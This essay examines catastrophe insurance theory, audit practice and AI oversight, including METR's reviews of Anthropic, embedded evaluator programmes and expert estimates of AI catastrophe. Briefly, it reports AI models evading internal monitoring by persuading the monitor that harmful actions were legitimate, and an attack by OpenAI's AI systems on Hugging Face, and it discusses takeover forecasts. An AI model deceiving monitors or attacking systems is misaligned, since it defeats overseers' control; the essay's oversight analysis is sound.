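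Insurers had reasons to be afraid. Neil Doherty, a professor of insurance at the Wharton School, told Knowledge at Wharton, the school's business publication, that the cost of a hurricane is "fairly closed". People can survey the damage, and a hurricane does not usually bring huge numbers of lawsuits, deaths and injury claims from workers. The cost of the September attacks was potentially open-ended. Doherty's colleague Howard Kunreuther added that scientists and engineers can give some estimate of the chance of a hurricane or earthquake, but not of an attack.

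At first, events seemed to support Beck. An official of the US General Accounting Office told Congress that insurers and reinsurers had decided terrorism was "not an insurable risk at this time". Beck wrote in 2002 that private companies would be unwilling to bear the cost of future attacks. That November, Congress passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, under which the government shares losses from a large attack with private insurers.

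In *Catastrophe risk, insurance and terrorism*, the sociologists Ericson and Doyle (2004) studied how the American insurance industry and government dealt with the attacks. The study belongs with the research for their book *Uncertain Business*, which is based on ethnographic work on how people in the trade think and act. The book covers premature death, disability, earthquakes and terrorism. In these fields scientific data were variously missing, inadequate, contradictory or disputed, and insurers sometimes ignored the data they had. This supports O'Malley's view that insurers use a good deal of judgment even in fields as old as life insurance.

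Ericson and Doyle found that the insurance system compensated the losses of September 2001 reasonably well, despite various difficulties. Aradau and van Munster note that most of the cost fell on reinsurers. The industry then rearranged its markets so it could keep selling terrorism cover in many contexts, with the government as the "ultimate risk manager". Ericson and Doyle conclude that this contradicts many of Beck's claims about catastrophe and insurability.

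However, they also point out that insurers' decisions created shortages of cover. Insurers made these decisions under uncertainty, with a chance of windfall profits as well as enormous losses. Some customers could get insurance and others could not, which produced new kinds of inequality. When an insurer withdraws from a city centre after an attack, life there becomes less certain for everyone who needs a policy to get a loan.

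The evidence counts against Beck's prediction that private insurers would stop covering terrorism. It is weaker evidence against his more careful claim about "ultimate effects", because the government took on much of the largest possible loss. The act was meant to be temporary, to give the industry time to develop a private market. Bougen, in *The ‘Becoming’ Insurable of Terrorism Risk in the US*, reports that Congress extended it for two years in 2005 and for another seven in 2007. Congress extended it again in 2015 and 2019. Terrorism has therefore become insurable in America with public help, and nobody has shown that it would be equally insurable without that help.

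The speed of the change is also a problem for Beck. Terrorists were hardly more dangerous in October 2001 than in August, but insurers had changed their minds about how much a single attack could cost, and cover that had been almost free became very expensive. So the limits of insurability moved a long way in a few weeks while the hazard stayed much the same. Beck could answer that insurers had been wrong before and were now right. He made a similar point about the attacks in his 2006 lecture, saying that past experience leads people to anticipate the wrong kind of risk.

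### Calculable, but impossible to pool

Both sides of this debate tend to conflate whether anyone can calculate a hazard with whether an insurer can pool it. Early fire insurers pooled losses that they could not calculate exactly. Conversely, in the case of the 10,000 workers beside a single boiler, the chance of an explosion was known, but the workers' fund could not have paid for one.

Beck's argument is strongest on pooling and payment. In his 2006 lecture, he says that global risks have no fixed location and that nobody can calculate or compensate them. Dean and O'Malley do most damage to the claim about calculation and say much less about compensation. If a catastrophe destroyed most of the world's wealth, no unaffected group would remain to pay the victims, even if somebody had estimated its probability precisely. Dean's reply is only verbal for hazards like this, because calling them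 dangers instead of risks doesn't make the losses easier to share.

Few hazards are as extreme as that, and financiers keep finding ways to share very large losses. Bougen (2003), in *Catastrophe risk*, studied new methods of financing disasters, which he placed between worries about non-insurability and "the extremes of capitalist ingenuity". One such method is the catastrophe bond, in which investors lend money at a high rate of interest and lose some or all of it if a specified disaster happens. An insurer can then draw on pension funds and other investors far richer than itself. But the method still needs investors whose money survives the disaster.

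Other researchers no longer treat the limit of insurance as fixed. *Solidarity, Markets, and the Regulation of Flood Risks* follows private flood insurance in Germany and England from the 1990s onwards. It challenges Beck's emphasis on the scale and complexity of the damage by asking how people organize insurance at its limit. Beck moved some way towards this view in *World at Risk*, a lecture he gave in Seoul in 2008, where he said that traditional methods of assessing, managing and insuring risk are "no longer fully functional". That claim is much easier to defend than the claim that they have collapsed.

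### Precaution

Governments still have to respond to hazards that statistics and compensation cannot handle. Ewald gave one answer in his essay on Descartes's malicious demon. The philosopher René Descartes had imagined a powerful demon that deceived him about everything, so that he could find out what he could not doubt. In a passage that O'Malley quotes, Ewald asks decision-makers to use doubt in a similar way, by imagining the worst consequence such a demon could have hidden in something that looks innocent before they approve it.

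This is precaution, which means acting against a serious possible harm before anyone has established its probability or cause. An insurer ignores an isolated suspicion until it shows up in the figures, but Ewald's precautionary official has to take doubtful hypotheses and even far-fetched forecasts seriously. Ewald thought this would do serious harm, because a society governed this way would stop valuing enterprise and innovation.

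O'Malley doubts that precaution halts activity to this extent in practice. He cites the legal scholar Elizabeth Fisher, who found that precaution can encourage research into suspected harms and open up discussion between politicians, scientists and businesses. In 2000 the European Commission described precaution as a structured way of remedying scientific uncertainty. For example, a regulator that suspects a new pesticide harms bees could ban it, or could allow it in a few regions for three years and require the manufacturer to pay for a study. Both decisions are precautionary, and the second produces the data that an ordinary risk assessment needs.

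Michel Callon and his colleagues, whom O'Malley also discusses, argue that considering the worst case does not oblige anyone to act as if it were true, because otherwise every decision would end in an impasse. O'Malley's doubt is reasonable, but he relies on other people's accounts and does not count how many products or projects precautionary rules have stopped. He also accepts that precaution, even in its milder form, works by imagining harms and trying to prevent them.

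### Preparedness and pre-emption

Preparedness starts from the opposite assumption, that some catastrophes will happen whatever anyone does, so its practitioners try to manage the consequences. Collier (2008), in *Enacting catastrophe*, traces its main technique, the "enactment" of possible disasters, from American planning for nuclear attack in the late 1940s to the modelling of natural hazards in the 1960s and 1970s, and then to the assessment of terrorism.

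A city worried about a bomb in a railway station, for example, can combine a model of the blast with a map of nearby buildings and an estimate of how many people are there at noon. It might find that its hospitals need 300 more beds, without having to know the probability of a bomb. Terrorism insurers use similar models, but they do need a probability, which they get by asking experts. O'Malley calls their estimates no more than informed guesswork, although he thinks evidence from natural disasters, military damage and reactor failures probably gives a reasonable idea of the harm.

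Pre-emption means striking first at a possible source of danger. Governments had traditionally justified pre-emptive attacks with evidence that an enemy was about to strike. In its 2002 National Security Strategy, the United States claimed a right to act even if the time and place of the enemy's attack remained uncertain. O'Malley describes the 2003 invasion of Iraq in these terms, with the invaders acting as if Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. He thinks the operation would have looked much the same whether or not the weapons existed.

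Aradau and van Munster group these responses under the name "precautionary risk". They accept that terrorism could do unlimited harm and that nobody can calculate its probability, but they reject Beck's conclusion that control has therefore become an illusion. The "war on terror" involved, in their words, "an insatiable quest for knowledge", including surveillance, intelligence and the profiling of populations. They also see the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq and the indefinite detention of suspects in Britain as precautionary attempts to avoid a catastrophic future, whatever the consequences.

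Some of these techniques are new kinds of calculation. O'Malley describes the geographer Louise Amoore's work on computer rules for screening air passengers. If somebody pays cash, chooses a certain meal and flies a certain route, the program flags them for officials to investigate further. The rule needs no theory of why these things go together, and officials may drop it after a short time. Beck pictures risk calculation as relying on long records and established causes, so his account does not cover methods like this. None of these authors measures whether the methods find terrorists.

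A calculation may also stop being useful if it includes an unlimited loss. If the loss in Learned Hand's formula is infinite, any probability above zero justifies any burden, and a rumour counts for as much as a well-supported warning. The same reasoning can recommend opposite policies. Beck pointed out that a government could fear catastrophe if it left Iraq alone, but that the decision to invade also rested on not knowing what weapons Iraq had. A war may itself cause a disaster, so the possible loss could be infinite whether or not the government invaded.

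### A fact about the hazard or about the technique?

Beck argues that whether a catastrophe's risk can be calculated depends mainly on the hazard itself, whereas Dean and O'Malley argue that it depends on the techniques people use. Computer models of extreme events support Dean and O'Malley. Taylor's *Catastrophes and insurance* (2008) explains that these models have made it possible to estimate many extreme risks that insurers had found intractable. Even when a kind of storm is too rare for insurers to estimate its risk from past losses, they can still price it if modellers understand how storms form and damage buildings.

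But Taylor also expects these techniques to be inadequate for emerging global threats such as those from biotechnology. The difficulty may be temporary if it comes from missing data or poor models. It will be harder to overcome if the danger comes from people, such as terrorists, who change their plans when they learn how others are looking for them. If a disaster could happen only once and leave nobody able to pay for it, better data would still not give an insurer a series of cases or solvent policyholders.

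One way to decide between the two views is to see whether uninsurable hazards become insurable as techniques improve. If more records, better models or more capital make the difference, the earlier limit was largely technical. If they don't, Beck's explanation becomes more plausible. AI is a hard case for this test, since forecasters already assign probabilities to a catastrophe that has never happened, and insurers have to decide which losses from AI to cover.

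## Power on the audit society, and audits of AI

An insurer or regulator with no record of past losses can still send somebody to check whether a company controls a danger properly. Michael Power thought Britain had come to depend on this kind of checking without much evidence that it worked. In *The Audit Society* (1997), he argues that auditing spread far beyond companies' accounts from the early 1980s, as people in Britain and North America began to carry out medical, environmental, teaching and value-for-money audits.

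Power traced this growth to political demands for accountability. British governments were giving hospitals, schools and agencies more control over their own budgets. Ministers who no longer ran a service directly wanted proof that it was run well.

These activities vary so much that the argument is hard to test. Doctors who compare their treatment of asthma with a guideline are doing something very different from an accountant who certifies a bank's balance sheet. Power had already replied to this objection in a 1994 essay, where he said that what the various practices "really" are matters less than how people use the idea of audit. That reply is adequate for a history of the idea, but it does not tell us whether any particular kind of audit succeeds.

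### Checking the system instead of the work

Auditors cannot check everything. Suppose a company pays a million invoices a year and its auditor checks 60 at random. If all 60 are correct, she can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 5 per cent of the million are wrong. Nearly 50,000 could still be wrong, and testing enough invoices to rule that out would be expensive. She therefore also examines the company's internal controls, for instance whether the person who orders goods can approve the payment for them. If the controls look sound, she relies on them and tests fewer invoices.

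Power called this the control of control, and thought it was the main thing that spread from finance to other fields. An assessor who uses the same method on a university reads course outlines, student questionnaires and committee minutes, none of which shows directly whether the students understand chemistry. The university needs these documents to pass the assessment, so it starts to produce them, and may redesign its courses around outcomes that are easy to document. In Power's account, organizations rebuild themselves to make audits possible, rather than being auditable already.

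Failures did surprisingly little to discredit auditing. In 1991 regulators closed the bank BCCI over a huge fraud, and after the publisher Robert Maxwell died that year, it emerged that he had plundered his companies' pension funds. Auditors had approved the accounts in both cases. Critics blamed the particular audit firms and asked for tougher audits. Power thought auditing could survive such scandals because nobody had said clearly what a successful audit must achieve.

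### Decoupling and colonization

Power described two ways in which audits fail. In the first, decoupling, an organization satisfies its auditors without changing its ordinary work. A hospital might set up a compliance office to write the policies and receive the inspectors, so that the surgeons hardly notice an inspection. Jane Broadbent and Richard Laughlin found something like this in British schools and GP practices in the 1990s, where a few members of staff dealt with the government's reforms and shielded their colleagues from them.

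In colonization, the audit changes the work by pushing people towards whatever the auditors can measure. The British government has graded universities' research since 1986 and uses the grades to distribute money. A historian who needs ten years for a major book may write four articles instead, because the articles will be ready for the next round of grading.

Together these concepts can explain almost any outcome. A critic can call it decoupling if practice stays the same after an audit, and colonization if practice changes. Alleging colonization also requires separate evidence that the change was for the worse. Power has moved some way towards his critics on this. In *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society*, Power (2019) writes that accounting and auditing are "not inherently value-subverting" and may add value. In *Twenty-five years of the audit society*, Power (2024) also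 responds to criticism about the mechanism that sustains the effects of auditing. He points to the audit trail, the records people leave so that somebody can check their work later, and thinks that making these records gradually shapes the organization.

### Managing the risk to one's own reputation

In *The Risk Management of Everything* (2004), a lecture also published as a short book, Power extended the argument from audit to risk management. He worried about organizations that manage the danger to themselves instead of the danger to the public. A social worker's primary risk is that a parent will hurt a child, and her secondary risk is that people will blame her department if it happens. She can reduce the secondary risk by recording every phone call, even if this leaves her less time to visit the child.

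Almost anything can damage a reputation, so the work of protecting one has no natural limit. In *Risky business*, Power describes organizations on "an endless quest for knowing the unknowable". *Reputational risk as a logic of organizing in late modernity* (Power, Scheytt and colleagues, 2009) goes further and treats concern for reputation as a pervasive way of organizing.

The distinction is useful, but the two kinds of risk often overlap. A company that fears a scandal over a poisoned product has a good reason to keep its products safe. But it may protect its reputation without making its products safer when looking careful costs less than being careful, or when outsiders cannot tell the difference.

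### Some audits do change conduct

Experiments on several kinds of audit have found better results than a reader of Power might expect. A 2012 Cochrane review by Noah Ivers and colleagues covered 140 randomized trials in which health workers received feedback on an audit of their own practice. In the typical trial, feedback raised the share of patients who received the recommended care by about 4 percentage points, a modest improvement in care and not just in paperwork.

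In a 2007 study, Benjamin Olken examined road building in more than 600 Indonesian villages. Some villages knew that government auditors would examine their project, while the others faced about a 4 per cent chance of an audit. To measure theft, Olken had engineers dig samples out of the finished roads and estimate what the materials had cost. Making an audit certain reduced missing spending by about 8 percentage points.

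A later experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows that who pays an auditor affects what the auditor reports. Esther Duflo and colleagues reported in 2013 that factories there chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and that these auditors tended to report readings just below the legal limit when the true ones were higher. The researchers assigned other auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had some of their measurements repeated. These auditors were about 80 per cent less likely than those under the usual system to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories then polluted less.

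Someone measured the roads in Indonesia and the smoke in Gujarat independently of the auditors' reports. Power's criticism is strongest where nobody can make such independent measurements, or where nobody tries to.

### New York's audits of hiring software

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers to get a yearly independent bias audit of certain software that helps them choose whom to hire or promote, and to post a summary online. The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each group by dividing its selection rate by that of the group with the highest rate. If the software advances 40 per cent of men and 30 per cent of women, the ratio for women is 30 / 40 = 0.75. American employment lawyers often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, but Local Law 144 does not set a pass mark.

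In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 students check the websites of 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that employers must give to applicants. Yet the researchers could not say that the other employers had broken the law, because it covers software only if the output largely replaces or substantially assists human judgment, and each employer decides whether its own software qualifies. An employer that tells recruiters to treat the software's score as one factor among several may conclude that it needs no audit.

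Nearly all the posted audits reported ratios above 0.8. The software may have been fair, but employers with worse results also had a reason to decide that the law did not apply to them.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the city's rules also let auditors decide how to gain access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Auditors may leave out data from certain periods if they disclose the choice. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) describe a tool that their audit company built to streamline compliance with the law. They also list problems with the required metrics, the reliability of the data and which groups the audits include. Because their company sells audits, it has an interest in more demanding rules, but also in not calling existing audits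 worthless.

In December 2025, an audit by the New York State Comptroller's office, *Enforcement of Local Law 144*, found that the city department responsible had barely enforced the law. The department had received only two complaints in about two years. Its staff had found one case of non-compliance among 32 companies, while the state's auditors found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies. Three quarters of the test calls the auditors made to the city's helpline about hiring software never reached the department.

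The New York case supports Power's view that audits fitted to a fixed calculation are weak, but not his view that they tend to spread. He described organizations that arranged their work around auditors, whereas most of these employers posted nothing. The best evidence of the law's failure came from another audit, in which researchers checked the companies' websites directly.

### Self-assessment under the EU's AI Act

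The European Union's AI Act makes the provider of a high-risk system, such as software for hiring or scoring exams, show that it meets the Act's requirements before selling it. The Act calls this a conformity assessment. For most of the listed uses the provider does the assessment itself, in three steps under Annex VI:

- It verifies that its quality management system meets the Act's rules.
- It examines its technical documentation to decide whether the AI system meets the requirements.
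- It verifies that the way it designed the system, and its plan for monitoring the system after sale, match the documentation.

The provider then signs a declaration, puts the CE mark on the product and enters most such systems in an EU database. An outside body takes part mainly for some biometric systems and for AI in products that already need outside approval, such as many medical devices.

Two of the three steps check the management system or compare a process with its documents, so the procedure is close to what Power described. It also lacks an independent auditor, which even his weakest examples had. The mark on the product would look the same whether or not the company had carried out the steps conscientiously.

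After a company assesses its own system, national authorities can demand the documents and, in some circumstances, the source code. A company that breaks the high-risk rules risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover. Whether self-assessment is a ritual will depend largely on how often officials test the AI systems rather than only read the documents. There is no record to judge yet because the high-risk duties do not yet apply.

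### What METR found at Anthropic

The developers of the most advanced models have started to let outsiders examine them more closely. Anthropic publishes risk reports in which it argues from its own evidence that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. It has asked METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models, to review parts of these reports.

In May METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's case that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. The case relied heavily on a survey of 16 employees. METR objected to the survey's size and framing, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". With a sample this small, even if all 16 had answered "no" to a question, about 17 per cent of their colleagues could plausibly still answer "yes". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence, and called the evidence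 in Anthropic's report inadequate.

METR expected Anthropic to revise the report in response. METR also recommended evidence that would give earlier warning than a survey. By August, Anthropic was using leading indicators of how much AI accelerated its research. This looks like a change in practice, though Anthropic may have made it for its own reasons.

On 20 October, METR published another review, on the danger from models that pursue goals their developers did not intend. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Evaluators Employee-Like Access* (Akinai, 2026), a Japanese news report, summarizes the findings. METR agreed that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to do great harm, and it gave little credit to Anthropic's safeguards. It doubted that Anthropic's methods would reliably have revealed a high risk. A test of whether models could evade internal monitoring had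 missed some tactics that models later used in real incidents, such as persuading the monitor that a harmful action was legitimate.

These findings count against the view that audits of AI are only a ritual. METR disagreed with its host in public and asked for a direct test of the safeguards, in which someone would attack the whole monitoring system to see what got through.

The reviews published on 5 November are more mixed. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the risk was low, but concluded that the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's report. The public version said AI was accelerating research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below 2,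 and Anthropic thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

Anthropic's public sentence was accurate, but it made the company sound further from 2 than it was. Readers know this because an outsider saw the private version. But they could not see much of the evidence behind METR's own conclusions. Anthropic could redact anything non-public from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe which important evidence was missing.

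### Who may redact, delay or veto

Anthropic said on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had begun to give a METR team access like that of its own employees. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators have company equipment, desks and access to internal tools. Anthropic withholds customer data, legally privileged material and, in most cases, details of how it builds its models.

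OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Its four assessors are METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce, and each works on a limited subject. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of the terms. Transluce's staff have six weeks to study OpenAI's tests for deception and similar behaviour. They can read the models' raw reasoning, but OpenAI approves the staff and decides whether they may see anything more.

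| Evaluators | Redaction | Delay or veto |
| --- | --- | --- |
| METR's team at Anthropic | Anthropic can remove information in categories agreed beforehand, and decides what falls within them | Anthropic cannot veto publication |
| Evaluators on Anthropic's lowest level of access | Anthropic controls what they may publish | Anthropic must approve publication |
| OpenAI's four assessors | OpenAI can remove confidential information | OpenAI can request a delay; Transluce may not publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |

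The restriction on internal models matters because a developer may use its most capable model for months before the public hears of it. Transluce will give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and can say publicly whether OpenAI's restrictions affected its conclusions. METR has a similar right to say what access Anthropic gave it. These statements are useful because readers who know that evidence is missing can at least give the conclusion less weight.

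OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September. Transluce says its access is not comparable. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), safety researcher Sydney Von Arx complained that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for such work and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme and the choice of assessors but thinks it falls short of Altman's promise.

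Anthropic compares its arrangement to the examiners whom bank regulators station inside large banks. The comparison is too favorable, because a bank cannot send its examiners away. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. He also quotes METR's admission that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and thinks an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw. METR's critical reviews suggest that these ties have not silenced it. But his point about authority still stands, because METR can publish a warning but cannot stop a model's release.

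Funding is also a difficulty. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, while saying that pooled or government funding would be better. Having the audited company pay its auditor produced false readings in Gujarat, though Accenture has much more reputation to lose than a small pollution auditor. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI beyond the cost of computing, equipment and office space.

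### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Evaluators also depend on employees willing to tell them what the documents leave out. On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reported both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI said that an investigation had found they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

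The three disputed this and accused OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak had been the company's technical contact for two outside evaluators who investigated an attack by OpenAI's AI systems on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He said OpenAI had told him the problem was how he communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared that the way OpenAI had communicated about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

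If the researchers are right, the company punished people who helped outsiders investigate it, which is a severe case of what Power called managing secondary risk. If OpenAI is right, it enforced the kind of confidentiality rule that any embedded evaluation needs. The public accounts do not show which is true. Either way, employees may become more cautious with evaluators. OpenAI's later rules could add to this caution, because if an unapproved employee contacts an assessor, the assessor must involve OpenAI before the two discuss anything of substance.

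### How to tell a ritual from a check

A critical report alone does not show that an audit works, because a company can publish it and change nothing. The best evidence would be that the evaluators found a fault, the company made a change because of it, and a later measurement showed that the danger had fallen. That measurement should come from someone who does not rely on the company's documents, like Olken's engineers.

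METR's request for attacks on Anthropic's monitoring would allow such a test. Suppose a team tries 100 harmful actions with the company's models and the monitors miss 30. Anthropic makes changes, and a few months later a different team tries 100 new actions that Anthropic's engineers have not seen. If the monitors now miss only 5, the evaluation has worked as a real check. The result is decoupling if they still miss about 30 and Anthropic has only added a chapter on monitoring to its next risk report. It is colonization if the monitors catch nearly all of the original 100 actions but still miss 30 of the new ones, because the engineers have fitted the system to the test.

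## Do probability estimates of AI catastrophe work as risk calculation?

The probability of an AI catastrophe has to come from people's judgment, because none has happened and so there are no cases to count. By contrast, a team that attacks a company's monitoring system 100 times can count how often it gets through. For catastrophe, researchers have surveyed AI specialists, run forecasting tournaments and asked experts to estimate each step on the way to a disaster. Many prominent people simply announce a figure, which the industry calls p(doom), short for "probability of doom".

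### What AI researchers answered in 2023

In autumn 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed people who had recently published at six leading AI conferences and journals (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). About 15 per cent of those they contacted, 2,778 people, took part. They suspected that wording would affect the answers, so they wrote three versions of the extinction question and gave each person at most one.

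| Cause of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" | Respondents | Median | Mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The means are well above the medians because a minority gave very high figures. The median in the second row is twice the median in the first, although the second event can't be more likely than the first. Extinction from an inability to control advanced AI is one way that AI advances could cause extinction. Different people answered the two questions, so each respondent may have been consistent, but mentioning a specific cause seems to have made the disaster easier to imagine.

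The same survey shows a larger effect in forecasts of automation. Respondents gave a 50 per cent chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047, but they did not give the same chance to the automation of every occupation until 2116. Grace and colleagues also cite an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on whether they first saw examples of very unlikely events.

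However, the two questions that Grace and her colleagues repeated from 2022 produced the same medians both times. The survey therefore seems to measure a fairly stable opinion, though that opinion may not be a good forecast.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Ezra Karger and colleagues at the US-based Forecasting Research Institute tried to improve forecasts through debate. Their tournament ran from June to October 2022 and included 80 experts on various global threats and 89 superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting political and economic events. Participants made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams and tried to change each other's minds. The organizers could not reward anyone for correctly predicting extinction, so for distant questions they partly rewarded participants for predicting what others would answer.

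The median AI expert gave a 3 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38 per cent. For a lesser catastrophe, in which AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, the figures were 12 and 2.13 per cent. Months of discussion hardly narrowed the gap. This makes it harder to treat the numbers as summaries of the evidence, since both groups had seen much the same arguments.

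### Multiplying the steps

A risk model divides the disaster into stages and asks for the probability of each. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith did this in a 2021 report, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, for the period up to 2070. He put the chance that it would become feasible to build capable, planning AI agents at 65 per cent. Each later figure assumes that the earlier steps have happened:

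- people have strong incentives to build such systems: 80 per cent
- safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe but attractive ones: 40 per cent
- some deployed systems seek power in harmful ways: 65 per cent
- this grows until humanity has lost power permanently: 40 per cent
- the result is an existential catastrophe: 95 per cent

Multiplying the six figures gives

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05

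The method's advantage is that a critic can say which step is wrong. But because the probabilities are multiplied, small disagreements at each step can change the total a lot. Someone who is 10 percentage points more optimistic at every step gets 1.6 per cent, and someone who is 10 points more pessimistic (treating the last step as certain) gets nearly 13 per cent. Carlsmith later raised his total to more than 10 per cent.

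Models of narrower harms can draw on more information. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity to estimate the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. Their median estimate was 0.3 per cent. It rose to 1.5 per cent if AI models could match expert virologists at solving laboratory problems, but only to 0.4 per cent if governments and companies also adopted safeguards such as screening orders for synthetic DNA. Most expected AI to match expert virologists at this only after 2030, but tests soon indicated that a model already had.

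SaferAI, a French nonprofit, published similar models of AI-assisted cyberattacks in December 2025. It combined experts' estimates of how many attackers there are, how often they try, how likely they are to succeed at each stage and how much damage they do. Cyberattacks happen every day, so researchers can at least compare the baseline with records, but they have no comparable records for Carlsmith's last three steps.

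### The figures of 2025 and 2026

Newer surveys show how much the estimates depend on who answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put a slightly reworded question from the 2023 survey to the audience at a Harvard event. The average answer before the event was 50.5 per cent. People who choose to attend an event on AI risk are not typical, and AI had also improved a great deal between the two surveys.

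Specialists differ for other reasons. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found that they tended to see AI either as a controllable tool or as an uncontrollable agent. Only 21 per cent had heard of "instrumental convergence", the argument that AI systems with very different goals would all find it useful to protect themselves and gain resources. The least worried experts knew least about such ideas. Learning the arguments may make people worry, or people who already worry may seek them out.

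In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (November 2026), the psychologist Kauk asked 241 AI models to estimate that risk. Their median answer was 10 per cent, and the middle 90 per cent of models answered between 3.5 and 15.8 per cent. The middle 90 per cent of human researchers in 2023 answered between 0 and 70 per cent. More expensive models gave higher figures. Kauk doubts that the models' answers are independent judgments, since 18 per cent of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters. He warns that AI may convey a consensus that humans do not have.

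More researchers gave their own estimates in September 2026, when Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, wrote on X that he thought the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was above 10 per cent. Scribner (2026) reported in *Here's how AI could kill us all* that questions about p(doom) then rose. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, called 10 per cent "a not unreasonable estimate", according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026). Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind gave a figure of at least 10 per cent, which he called "ridiculously high", in The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects higher estimates from other researchers.

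Paul Christiano made the most alarming near-term forecast. He helped invent the method of training AI on people's ratings of its answers and had just joined OpenAI's board, though he said he was speaking for himself. He opened a lecture in Toronto in November by saying that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes his definition of a takeover, in which AI systems pursue their own goals and "call the shots", and people could no more stop them than an ordinary citizen could stop the US military. He also saw "meaningful risks even in the next six to 12 months" (Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*) and put the risk of a takeover in the coming year at about 10% (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*).

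| Person | Estimate | Event | Period or condition |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | Above 10% | Human extinction | Within a decade |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI | About 50% | Human extinction | No period given |
| Marcus Williams, OpenAI | 70% | Human extinction | Within three years, if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 20% | Catastrophic harm to humanity | Within 20 years |
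| Paul Christiano | About 10% | AI takeover | Next year |

Estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe are for different events, and people easily lose track of the differences. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates from below 0.01 per cent (Yann LeCun) to 99.9 per cent (Roman Yampolskiy) and rightly warns that the forecasters define "doom" differently. It gives Paul Christiano's estimate as 46 per cent. Christiano published that figure in a 2023 blog post as the chance that humanity would irreversibly spoil its future, from any cause, within ten years of building powerful AI. He put the chance of an AI takeover at 22 per cent.

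In *Stop trusting the extinction math*, the journalist Shendruk (2026) objects that such estimates seem scientific but have no data behind them. Hinton more or less agrees. According to dig.watch's *Are we creating alien beings?*, he said of his own 20 per cent that "these numbers are all just gut feelings". People also arrive at 10 per cent suspiciously often, perhaps partly because it is a conventional way of saying that something is unlikely but far too likely to ignore. Shendruk unintentionally shows how a figure can change in retelling when she quotes Hubinger's "within the next decade" and then describes it as a forecast for 2030.

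### Frequencies and degrees of belief

None of these estimates meets Ewald's criteria for a risk. There is no record of past AI catastrophes, no population in which most members escape harm each year, and no sum of money that could represent the loss of everyone. Many statisticians would object to the estimates just because there are no past cases. The mathematician Richard von Mises held that a probability is the frequency of a result in a long series of similar events, and that it makes no sense to speak of one person's probability of dying. On this view, a 10 per cent chance of extinction is also meaningless as a probability.

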